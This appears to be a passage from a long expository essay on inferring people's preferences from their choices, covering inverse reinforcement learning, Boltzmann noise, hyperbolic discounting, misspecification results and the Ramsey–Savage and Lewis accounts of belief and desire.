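Economists derive the formula from *random utility*. Each time Nora chooses, a random shock raises or lowers the value of each option, and she takes the option with the highest total. Suppose the shocks are independent and follow the *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The chance that every total stays below some level x is then

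exp(−S e^(−βx)), where S = Σ exp(β × value)

Each option contributes one term to S, and its chance of having the highest total is that term divided by S. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with a high β when the shocks are small.

The shocks in this derivation don't have to be mistakes. Daniel McFadden, who developed the model for economics in the 1970s, used them to represent influences on a choice that the researcher can't see. For example, Nora might choose coffee on mornings after she has slept badly, and that might be the right choice for her. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure, and treatment B to everyone else. If the records leave out blood pressure, an observer may conclude that B is better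 and that doctors wrongly choose A a quarter of the time. But the records are equally consistent with doctors who never make a mistake. Benac and colleagues say that the choice between these explanations depends on whether one has more faith in the records or in the doctors. They choose the doctors, and calculate how much missing information it would take to make every decision look optimal.

If the shocks are mistakes, they don't favor any option, and larger mistakes are rarer. With β at 1 and two options, Nora picks the worse one 27% of the time when it is worse by 1 point, 5% of the time when it is worse by 3, and 0.7% of the time when it is worse by 5. This is reasonable for someone reaching for a drink while half asleep, but wrong for a tennis player whose nerves make him double fault most often on the most important points.

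Theories of content use normal conditions for a similar purpose, to separate the behaviour that fixes what a desire is about from error. Suppose Nora wants tea, but her kitchen is so dark that she pours coffee by mistake on six mornings out of ten. Stampe could set those mornings aside because the light was bad. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise with β at 1 will count them all and conclude that Nora values coffee more than tea by ln(6/4), or about 0.4. The observer doesn't have to say which conditions are normal, so he avoids the problem of the tuba and the star, but with two options he can never treat what Nora usually does as a mistake. Whyte rejected this restriction for desires in general, since a town full of imitation cherries doesn't make people want imitations.

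The observer could compromise by giving Nora a β close to zero whenever the kitchen is dark, so that he learns almost nothing from those mornings. He would then be relying on normal conditions himself, and he would have to know that darkness confuses her.

### Ten pounds today or fifteen tomorrow

Some errors are so regular that averaging can't remove them. Suppose Nora discounts money *hyperbolically*, so that a sum r arriving in d days is worth r/(1 + d) to her now. She takes £10 today over £15 tomorrow, because 10 is more than 7.5. But she prefers £15 in eleven days to £10 in ten days, because 1.25 is more than 0.91. If she can choose again on the tenth day, she will switch to the £10.

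An observer who assumes ordinary discounting multiplies a reward's value by γ for each day of delay. Choosing £10 today over £15 tomorrow implies that 10 is more than 15γ, so γ is below two thirds. Choosing £15 in eleven days over £10 in ten days implies that 15γ¹¹ is more than 10γ¹⁰, so γ is above two thirds, and no value of γ fits both choices.

| Option | Nora's value | Value if γ is 0.5 | Value if γ is 0.9 |
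|---|---|---|---|
| £10 today | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| £15 tomorrow | 7.5 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| £10 in ten days | 0.91 | 0.0098 | 3.49 |
| £15 in eleven days | 1.25 | 0.0073 | 4.71 |

The observer therefore has to treat one of Nora's choices as a slip. With γ at 0.5, he gets today's choice exactly right, but the distant sums are worth so little that he expects her to choose between them by tossing a coin. If Nora always makes each choice the same way, the best fit is roughly this one, because treating the distant choice as noise hurts the fit least. If he insists on a γ of 1 and estimates what the sums are worth to her from the data, he will conclude that she doesn't care whether she gets £10 or £15.

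He could notice that his model is wrong, but only by comparing it with another one. On his assumptions, if Nora leans towards the smaller sum in one choice, she can't lean towards the larger in the other, so the probability that she makes both choices as she does is at most a half. Over ten rounds, the probability of all her choices is below one in a thousand, while a hyperbolic model with little noise predicts them almost perfectly. If he just looks for the best reward function, he will get an answer with no warning that anything is wrong.

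Other discount curves cause the same trouble. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a result, going back to Robert Strotz in 1955, that only exponential discounting, which multiplies by a constant γ at each step, always avoids reversals like Nora's. It also cites extensive behavioural research finding that hyperbolic curves describe people better than exponential ones.

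Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to infer such biases and preferences together. In one of their examples, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Her preferences alone can hardly explain this, since another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started. It makes sense if she is *naive*, meaning that she discounts hyperbolically and doesn't foresee that the doughnuts will tempt her when she gets near them. Beth, who is *sophisticated*, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café to avoid it.

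The program models many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how steeply they discount the future, how noisy their choices are and whether they foresee their own changes of mind. It uses Bayes' theorem to infer which of these people would probably have walked that way. It infers that Alice is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the doughnut shop.

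That last inference illustrates a more general result. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person can reveal more about what she wants than a perfectly rational one, if the observer has the right model of her irrationality. A rational Alice would have gone straight to the café and shown only that she liked it best. By giving in, the naive Alice also shows roughly how much she likes doughnuts.

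In another of Evans and colleagues' examples, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model without temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The full model, which includes temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54% also said she preferred the café.

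This is only modest support. The margin of error on the 54% was seven points, so the judges may have been evenly split. The experiment also measured whether the program agrees with human observers, who could share a mistaken theory of temptation. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this, and say later work should prioritise finding a standard other than human judgement.

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

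Nobody will ever have a perfect model of Nora, so it matters how much an imperfect one can distort the result. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors are harmless for the standard planners when data is unlimited. The Boltzmann model still works with the wrong β, as long as it is positive, because changing β only scales the inferred rewards up or down without changing their order. It also works for many departures from the formula. If Nora takes the best action in each state most often, and sometimes takes each of the others, the inferred reward will have the right optimal policies even if her slips follow a different pattern, though it may still be wrong about which of two inferior options she prefers.

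A model that assumes people are perfectly optimal allows for no errors, so adding noise helps even when the noise has the wrong distribution. But the Boltzmann model still assumes that the best action is the most likely one, and Alice violates this assumption. At the door of the doughnut shop, the action that leads to her favourite restaurant isn't the one she is most likely to take.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, γ, or to wrong beliefs about where actions lead. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the second problem affects any model that computes a person's policy from the optimal values of her actions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct γ does not guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward,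 although they had supposed in 2022 that it would. On a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank every policy the same way and 1 means that their rankings are opposite, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, however small the error in γ.

The reason is potential shaping, which let the observer redescribe Nora's walk to the kitchen without changing her behaviour. Suppose her γ is 0.9 and he thinks it is 0.91. If he gives some place a Φ of 1,000, the additions to the reward cancel out with his γ, but with her real γ, 10 points (0.01 × 1,000) are left over every time she arrives there. A machine that planned with this reward and her real γ might send her there repeatedly.

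A Φ of 1,000 is far-fetched when the kitchen is worth 1, and a prior that favours moderate rewards would exclude it. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, but the remaining rewards must include the person's actual one. Their theorem is best read as showing that the accuracy of the answer depends on the prior as well as the planner.

They prove something similar about small errors in the observed policy. If tea is worth 0.001 more to Nora than coffee, and β is 1, she will pick tea 50.025% of the time. If coffee is worth 0.001 more, she will pick tea 49.975% of the time. An observer whose figures are off by a twentieth of a percentage point could therefore get her preference backwards. This mistake can matter, because someone who cares a great deal about which drink she gets but chooses almost at random would produce the same figures. The observer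 can't tell her from Nora, who hardly cares, because he can't separate β from the size of the rewards.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful, although they start with a negative result. For any set of demonstrations in which actions can vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts but whose reward is very different from the one the observer infers. Her behaviour differs from the model only at the precise actions in the data. Because a steering wheel has infinitely many possible angles, altering the probabilities at a few of them barely changes the policy overall, but the observer infers the reward from only those few.

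Real people's biases aren't designed to mislead inference from a particular data set. Hong and colleagues show that the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model if both the person and the model satisfy a smoothness condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, this means that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla as the reward for chocolate goes up. They also found simple navigation problems where the condition fails. But in their experiments with simulated biases and with people playing a moon-landing game, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

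Skalse and Abate object to two parts of Hong and colleagues' work. It assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and it measures error by the numerical distance between rewards. By that measure, a slight preference for tea and a slight preference for coffee are almost the same reward, although they lead to opposite choices. Both objections seem right, but they weaken the guarantee more than the experiments. For the biases that Hong and colleagues tested, a slightly better model probably does give a slightly better estimate of the reward. Nora's discounting is different, because an observer who expects a coin toss when she always makes the same choice has a model that is more than slightly wrong.

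Even with exactly the right discount curve, an observer who wants a machine to be more patient than Nora can't tell from her impatient choices what a patient version of her would do. The paper on non-exponential discounting shows that, in almost any environment where episodes end, some other reward function explains a hyperbolic person's behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies for a machine with an ordinary γ. The only exception is a γ that matches the person's discount for the first step, which is 0.5 for Nora.

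### Learners, short planners and poor demonstrators

Several papers from 2026 replace Boltzmann noise with models of more specific kinds of people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* compares two kinds of learner. The first is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can serve her nearly as well as she serves herself by guessing that her favourite option is whatever she chose last time. But he can't work out how much better that option is for her than the alternatives, just as he couldn't if she always chose the best one. He can work this out for the second kind of learner, whose choices settle into a Boltzmann pattern with a known β.

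People also plan only a limited distance ahead, and how far depends on the situation. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, built this into the planner and tested it on people playing two computer games. Their method predicted 64.7% of players' actions when crossing a road, compared with 54.9% for a standard method, and 71.8% compared with 62.9% when overtaking on a motorway. It inferred much the same reward as the standard method, so the better predictions came from a better account of how people plan and hardly changed the account of what they want.

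Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, specify only a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible, without describing her errors. They then keep every reward function consistent with all the limits. They prove that methods based on Boltzmann noise or on ranking the demonstrators can remain wrong by a fixed amount in cases where this method gets arbitrarily close to the right answer.

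The approach is appealing in Nora's case because a limit on the size of her losses covers systematic mistakes as well as random ones. Suppose she wants the £15 and loses 5 points whenever she takes £10 today. An observer who declares a limit of 5 keeps the hypothesis that she wants the £15, but one who declares a limit of 4 rejects it, even though it is true. The method therefore needs correct limits, and it is hard to see how anyone could know how much a person is losing before knowing what she wants.

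### Testing a model of error

One way to find out is to pay people. If an experimenter pays Nora 10p for each correct answer in some dull task, he knows roughly what she is after and can study her errors on their own. The Boltzmann formula then makes a precise prediction. If p is the probability that she picks the better of two options,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (how much better it is)

so the left side should rise in a straight line as the experimenter raises the stakes. It should also stay the same when he adds a third option. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee ran an early experiment of this type in 1951, offering people bets at poker dice. People accepted more often as the payoff rose, along a gradual curve with no sudden jump. That supports noise that depends on the stakes, though other formulas also produce gradual curves.

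The experimenter has to assume, as with the volunteers paid to make hot drinks, that people want only the money and that they make the same sorts of mistakes outside the experiment. But someone who makes random mistakes when answering questions for 10p might make systematic ones when deciding whether to save for retirement.

Response times provide a test that doesn't depend on payment. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer point out in *Time Will Tell* (2021) that if the shocks in a random utility model can have any distribution with an average of zero, how often someone chooses an option reveals nothing about what she prefers. Suppose that on 60% of mornings tea seems 1 point better than coffee to Nora, and on the other 40% coffee seems 3 points better. She usually picks tea, but on average she values coffee 0.6 points more. The Gumbel assumption rules out such lopsided shocks,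 but choice frequencies alone can't show that the assumption is correct.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues replace that assumption with the idea that people choose faster when the difference between the options feels larger. Nora's coffee mornings would then be quick and her tea mornings slow. They prove that someone prefers tea if, for every time t, she is at least as likely to choose tea within t seconds as to choose coffee within t seconds. Fast choices come from large differences, so the condition means that, for any given size, differences at least that large favour tea at least as often as coffee. The average difference must then favour tea too. Nora in the lopsided example fails this test because her fastest choices are all for coffee. She also fails the matching test for coffee because she picks tea more often overall. We therefore can't infer her preference with this method, but we also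 avoid inferring the wrong one.

But response times can't reveal temptation. If Alice turns into the doughnut shop without hesitation, the method will count this as strong evidence that she prefers doughnuts. It treats the average of her momentary feelings as her preference, and she feels tempted every time she gets near the shop.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

Evans and colleagues treated Alice's doughnut as a lapse and the café as what she really wanted. They modeled her discounting as a bias and took the undiscounted values as her preferences. Someone could instead count the discounting among her preferences, predict the same walk, and conclude that she wanted a doughnut by the time she reached the shop.

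Skalse and Abate give an example that makes the choice harder to avoid. Joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising there has a reward of −16 one step later, and the benefit has a reward of 30 one step after that. With the discount curve 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 to someone at home, so joining and exercising is the best thing to do. Once that person is in the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better. A naive person joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. A *resolute* person joins and exercises because that was the plan. All three have the same rewards and discount curve, and Skalse and Abate conclude that there is no longer an unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another.

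B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that economists say as little as possible about such cases. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, they separate the options from the circumstances of the choice, such as when a person chooses or how someone describes the options to her. One option is better for her than another only if she never chooses the worse one when both are available, whatever the circumstances. Nora picks £15 on day eleven over £10 on day ten if she decides today, but picks the £10 if she decides on day ten, so their criterion doesn't rank the two.

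A criterion that gives no answer whenever someone's choices are inconsistent offers a machine little guidance, and Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard choices that rest on a demonstrable misunderstanding. One of their examples is an American in London who looks left before stepping into the road. He doesn't want to be hit by a bus, and there is good evidence that he has misjudged where the traffic will come from. This evidence doesn't depend on any view about what he ought to want. There is similar evidence about Nora in her dark kitchen. But on day ten Nora knows exactly which sums she is choosing between and when each will arrive, so her choice can't be discarded as a misunderstanding.

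In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that much of behavioural economics uses the wrong model of human error. It treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The shell distorts the agent's consistent preferences, and the economist's job is to remove the distortion. Infante and colleagues object that psychology provides no evidence for such an agent. Suppose someone takes cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front and fruit when it puts fruit there. Even with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, he might still feel more like having whatever is at the front. Removing his errors of reasoning wouldn't necessarily reveal a settled preference.

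The distinction between an inner agent and its shell was drawn in a discussion of economics, but inverse reinforcement learning makes a similar one, with the reward function as the inner agent and the planner as the shell. This division does no harm when the error has an independent explanation, such as bad light or a mislabelled tin. It is harder to justify in the gym and £15 examples, where the only evidence of an error is that the person's choices conflict, and an observer could make them consistent by overruling either one.

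One defense of the inner agent is that people often judge their own choices to be mistakes. Evans and colleagues mention a smoker who smokes every day, wishes he could stop and regards his smoking as regrettable. His regret gives an observer a reason to treat the smoking as a mistake without relying on a theory of rational choice. This seems a good reason, and it would apply to Alice if she left the doughnut shop angry with herself. But not everyone who changes their mind regrets it, and someone who feels regret in the evening may feel none the next morning.

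Sugden has argued elsewhere for protecting people's opportunities and letting them choose, without trying to identify their true preferences. A machine that followed this approach in looking after Nora's money would keep both sums available until day ten. She would then take the £10, so the machine would in effect have favoured her preference on day ten over the one she has today, when she is asking for help.

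## Do beliefs and priors have to be assumed as well?

When Nora chose between £10 and £15, she knew exactly what she would get and when. Most choices are less certain, so they depend on what she believes as well as what she wants.

Suppose she takes an umbrella to work. If it rains, she is 4 points better off with the umbrella than without it. If it stays dry, she is 1 point worse off for having carried it. She thinks the chance of rain is 0.5, so she expects to gain

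0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5

But perhaps she thinks the chance of rain is only 0.2, hates getting wet and hardly minds carrying things. If the umbrella is worth 10 points to her in the rain and costs her 0.625 points when it's dry, she expects to gain

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−0.625) = 1.5

In both cases, the product of probability and gain is 2 for rain and −0.5 for dry weather, and her choice depends only on these products. The observer could pick any other chance of rain between 0 and 1 and find gains that give the same products.

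Weather forecasts don't help much to tell the two accounts apart. If Nora always does what she expects to be best, then on either account she leaves the umbrella at home only when a forecast cuts the odds of rain to less than a quarter of what they were. Boltzmann noise would make the accounts slightly easier to distinguish. After a forecast that triples the odds of rain, a Nora with a β of 1 takes the umbrella 94% of the time on the first account and 98% on the second. To use this difference, the observer has to trust the Boltzmann formula and know how much the forecast changed her estimate of the odds.

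The two accounts imply different advice. Suppose a machine has a better forecast than Nora does and knows the chance of rain is 0.1. On the first account, taking the umbrella loses her half a point on average, so the machine should tell her to leave it. On the second, taking it gains her about 0.44 points on average, so the machine should tell her to take it.

### What Ramsey and Savage proved

Two famous theorems seem to show that this can't happen. Frank Ramsey sketched the first in 1926, and Leonard Savage proved the second in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, gives their general form. If someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, only one combination of degrees of belief and strengths of desire would produce those preferences in a person who maximises expected utility. (The zero and the unit of utility remain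 a matter of convention, as they do for temperature.)

Ramsey's method starts with something Nora doesn't care about for its own sake, such as how a coin lands. Suppose she prefers tea to coffee, but is indifferent between "tea if heads, coffee if tails" and the reverse. She must then think that heads and tails are equally likely. From her choices between gambles on the coin, we can work out how far apart her utilities are, and then use those utilities to find her other probabilities. If she is indifferent between a certain 3 points of utility and a gamble that yields 10 points if it rains and nothing otherwise, she gives rain a probability of 0.3.

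This works only if the prize is worth 10 points to her in the rain. Savage similarly requires Nora to rank consequences in the same order whatever the weather, but that doesn't quite exclude the swap. Suppose she is indifferent to a bet that wins her £1 if it rains and loses her £1 if it doesn't. If £1 is always worth the same to her, she thinks the chance of rain is 0.5. But she would also be indifferent if she thought the chance was 0.2 and £1 was worth 2.5 points to her in the rain and 0.625 points in dry weather, since 0.2 × 2.5 and 0.8 × 0.625 are both 0.5. She prefers more money to less in any weather, so she breaks none of Savage's axioms. Savage's theorem shows that only one interpretation gives each consequence the same value in every state, but it doesn't show that this interpretation is true.

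Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage in 1971. A man's wife is about to have an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He would rather bet $100 on her survival than on the toss of a coin, because the money would mean little to him if she died. Under Savage's method, this preference would mean that he thinks she will probably live.

Savage's theorem also needs a great many acts, since every rule that assigns a consequence to each state of the world must count as an act. This includes rules that assign the same consequence to every state. If getting soaked in the rain is one of the consequences, Nora must therefore have preferences about an act that gets her soaked in the rain even on a dry day.

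### Lewis's interpreter

These theorems interested philosophers because they seemed to offer a way to get from physical facts to mental ones. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. The interpreter should choose beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does, and that are roughly the ones he ought to have, given the life he has led.

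In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* (2021), Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argued that the interpreter can't succeed by relying on a representation theorem, because any such theorem will leave Karl's beliefs undetermined, apply to nobody, or require facts the interpreter doesn't have.

The theorem that Lewis and Donald Davidson admired belongs to Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, and its axioms are relatively mild. But the theorem fixes only the products of probability and utility. An example adapted from Hattiangadi and Stefánsson has two propositions. The first is that it will snow in London and Karl will have a successful career, and the second is that it will snow in Copenhagen and he will have one. On Jeffrey's scale, a proposition that is bound to be true has a desirability of 0.

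| Proposition | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow in London and a successful career | 0.25 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.625 |
| Snow in Copenhagen and a successful career | 0.30 | 1 | 0.39 | 1 |

The new columns use a method that Schwarz, in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, credits to Ethan Bolker and Kurt Gödel. Each probability is multiplied by (1 + 0.3 × desirability), and each desirability is multiplied by 1.3 and divided by that same factor. This multiplies the product of each probability and its desirability by 1.3, so all of Karl's preferences stay the same, provided that no possibility has a desirability below about −3.3. But he thinks the Copenhagen proposition is more likely in the old columns and the London proposition is more likely in the new ones. If there is a fact about which he believes more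 strongly, we can't infer it from his preferences.

Savage's theorem gives a single answer, but it requires preferences about impossible acts. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have shown that two acts with the same consequence in every state are enough, which is a great improvement. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that even two are too many for somebody who thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone. That person would need preferences about an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Elliott is less troubled, because whether such acts are possible depends on how finely one divides up consequences. If someone cared about only two or three things, it might be easy to find acts that guarantee each of them. Most people care about more than that, so the objection seems good against using the theorem to interpret people in general.

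Other theorists add information to Jeffrey's theory until only one interpretation of a person fits. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions the person believes more strongly, but the interpreter was supposed to discover those facts. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, Karl might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. An interpreter can offer him chicken and wine or beef and beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that no choice of dinner would reveal how he ranks the two conditionals.

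### Did Lewis need the theorems?

In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott replies that this was never Lewis's theory. Someone can conform perfectly to Jeffrey's decision theory without satisfying all the axioms of the theorem, some of which are there to make the proof work. Lewis also never claimed that preferences settle beliefs and desires. In his later papers, he identified a belief or desire with an inner physical state that typically plays a certain causal role in creatures of Karl's kind. That role includes how the state responds to evidence and what Karl would do if his evidence were different. For example, Karl may be afraid of clowns even if the circus never comes to town.

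Elliott agrees with Hattiangadi and Stefánsson that choices don't determine beliefs and desires, but he also objects to the theorems' starting point, a complete ranking of options. To find out how Karl ranks dancing like a chicken against singing a Springsteen ballad, an interpreter would have to know what he would do if those were his only options. But Karl would have to notice that all his other options had vanished, and he would then believe some very strange things about the world, so his choice would be poor evidence of what he prefers now. The interpreter can more sensibly ask how Karl would act if he saw or heard something different, but the answers don't yield a complete ranking.

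Lewis himself argued that even the facts about evidence and action together leave much undetermined. Elliott illustrates this with three possible worlds that agree on everything Karl will ever do or sense.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interpretation: probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary interpretation: value | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Twisted interpretation: probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
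| Twisted interpretation: value | 7 | 7 | 5 |

In both interpretations, the three worlds have a total probability of 0.6 and an average value of 7. No evidence and none of Karl's actions will ever distinguish between these worlds, so he behaves the same way under both interpretations for the rest of his life. But in the ordinary interpretation he thinks World 3 is the most likely and the best of the three, while in the twisted one he is certain that it isn't the actual world.

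Lewis therefore added what he called principles of humanity, which favour some beliefs and desires over others before the interpreter considers what Karl does. They limit which basic desires people can have (a basic desire for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible), which hypotheses they can find plausible before they have any evidence, and how gerrymandered the content of an attitude can be. Lewis's example of a gerrymandered desire is the desire to live a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks.

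These principles would help with the snow example. If Karl has seen many winter weather reports and learns from them as people normally do, he probably thinks snow is more likely in Copenhagen. If Nora lives where it rains one day in five and has heard no forecast, 0.2 is the reasonable probability of rain to attribute to her. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson observe that naturalness alone wouldn't be enough, because neither of two probability functions need be more natural than the other.

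They also object that the interpreter can't judge whether Karl's beliefs suit his evidence without first knowing what his experiences represent and what he believed beforehand. Elliott answers that Lewis meant to define experiences, beliefs, desires and options together, like the unknowns in a set of equations. That removes the circularity, but a set of equations can still have many solutions. Whether Lewis's equations have few enough depends on the principles of humanity, which he only sketched.

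### Changing the decision theory

Schwarz asks whether the problem comes from Jeffrey's decision theory, which is *evidential*. It values an act by averaging over the worlds in which the person performs it. Suppose nothing Karl could do settles the colour of unseen emeralds. For each complete description of what he does, an interpreter can shift all of its probability to a world where those emeralds are blue, and give that world the description's old average value. Karl would act as he does now, but would count as certain that unseen emeralds are blue.

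In *causal* decision theory, a person weighs the results of every act by the same probabilities for how the world is, so an interpreter can't adjust the probabilities for each act separately. This blocks the emerald swap as it stands. Schwarz suspects that a modified version would still work, since it would be odd if one theory left nearly everything open and the other left nothing open. The umbrella case suggests he is right. It divides the probability of rain by 2.5 and multiplies the value of every act in the rain by 2.5, so every act keeps the same expected value in causal decision theory too.

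Schwarz tentatively concludes that how a theory individuates acts and outcomes matters more than how it calculates their value. To learn which color Karl thinks the emeralds are more likely to be, we could ask whether he would rather win a prize if they are green or if they are blue. This works if winning the prize is the same outcome in both cases. But if an outcome is an entire possible world, winning on green and winning on blue are always different outcomes, and Karl could value them differently.

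A designer faces the same decision when choosing the inputs of a reward function. Bets can reveal how likely Nora thinks rain is if the function gives "has £1" the same score in any weather, but not if it has separate scores for "has £1 in the rain" and "has £1 in the dry". The simpler function makes her beliefs identifiable by ruling out people like the man in Aumann's letter.

### Two people who choose alike

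Suppose now that an observer knows all of Karl's beliefs. Karl's choices still don't determine the zero or the unit of his utilities, because adding 100 to every utility, or doubling them all, changes none of his choices. This is a problem only when someone has to weigh his wants against another person's.

Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, describes two people, Bob and Bob\*, who have led very similar lives and would make the same choices. Bob hates running and most other things, to varying degrees, while Bob\* loves them. Both choose a run over an evening of television, Bob because it's less awful and Bob\* because it's more delightful. Williams thinks Bob\* does in fact have a stronger desire to run than Bob, and that a theory of desire should explain why.

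An interpreter who gives Bob and Bob\* the most reasonable desires for their lives may wrongly give both the same ones, because the two men have had the same sensory experiences and the same results from their choices. Williams therefore adds *affect*, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of experiences, to the facts that determine what people want. Bob's life has been full of displeasure and Bob\*'s full of pleasure. Williams rejects the principle that enjoying hot chilli gives someone a reason to want it, but argues for another link between affect and desire.

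Affect might help with the umbrella as well. If Nora is only mildly annoyed when she gets soaked, that counts against the explanation that she hates it. But Williams starts from how experiences feel, as well as from what people perceive and intend, so his theory isn't naturalistic in the sense of avoiding mental terms. He leaves open what affect ultimately is. A facial expression or a heart rate also isn't a feeling, so a machine that measured them would need a further assumption to connect them to feelings.

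### Beliefs in machine learning

Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids the umbrella problem by treating Nora's beliefs as accurate. Economists make a similar assumption, called *rational expectations*, in *dynamic discrete choice*, their own method for inferring preferences from sequences of choices. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, both methods assume that people maximise an expected reward based on their beliefs about how their actions affect what happens.

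This assumption removes most of the unknowns. With 10 states and 3 actions, Nora's policy supplies 20 independent numbers, two for each state, and her reward function has 30. Her beliefs about where each action leads add 270 more, because each of the 30 pairs of state and action needs nine independent probabilities. If the observer had to infer both her rewards and her beliefs from her policy, he would have 20 equations and 300 unknowns.

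In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that economists can infer people's rewards from their choices only after specifying the discount factor, the distribution of the random shocks and the rewards of one reference option. Their result also assumes that people's expectations are known. If those expectations are rational, economists can estimate them from data on what followed each choice.

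The assumption is reasonable when people have had plenty of practice, but even then it can lead an observer to mistake a false belief for a preference. The same survey describes what may be the largest published use of IRL, a model of route choice for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, trained on 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But suppose many drivers avoid a side street because they wrongly think it's slow. An observer who sees only their routes, and assumes they know how long each one takes, will conclude that they dislike the street. A route planner based on that conclusion would keep sending them the long way round.

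One remedy is to learn people's beliefs where their goals are known. Reddy, Dragan and Levine did this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), which treats a person's apparent mistakes as sensible actions given a wrong idea of how the controls work. They estimated that idea from tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer what the person was trying to do in new tasks. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, this gave a more accurate model of what people intended. The method assumes that people's beliefs about the controls stay the same across tasks.

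In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Charles Manski recommends asking people directly how likely they think things are. An observer who asked Nora about the chance of rain could tell whether she put it at 0.5 or 0.2, if she answered honestly and knew what she believed. Lewis's interpreter couldn't begin this way, because he doesn't yet know what Karl's words mean.

Knowing somebody's goals isn't enough to predict what they will do, either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an observer who can see an AI system's decisions, their results and the score it is trying to maximise, but not its model of the world. The paper assumes the system is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watches it.

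In their example, the system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two patients in five have healthy blood pressure. Of these, half do well on A and all do well on B. The system then has to treat people who take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The data don't show how the other three-fifths would respond to either treatment once their blood pressure had changed. One model of the world fits the data perfectly and predicts that 80% of all patients will now do well on B and 20% on A. Another fits equally well and predicts 40% on B and 80% on A. The observer can't tell which model the system has, and so can't tell which treatment it will choose.

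Bellot and colleagues calculate how much he can still infer. He can infer only that the system rates B somewhere between 0.4 worse than A and 0.8 better, so he can't exclude either treatment. They also prove exactly when an observer can exclude a decision. Roughly, it gets easier if the new condition was already common in the old environment. If nearly everyone had had healthy blood pressure from the start, the two models could have differed only a little.

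The result is about artificial agents, but the reasoning should also apply to Nora. If someone gave her a new kind of umbrella, an observer who knew exactly how much she hated getting wet would still need to know how well she expected the umbrella to work.

### What a prior over rewards says about people

When behaviour is consistent with several rewards, a Bayesian observer uses a prior to choose between them. Designers often pick a prior because it makes the calculation easier, but every prior is also a claim about what people are likely to want.

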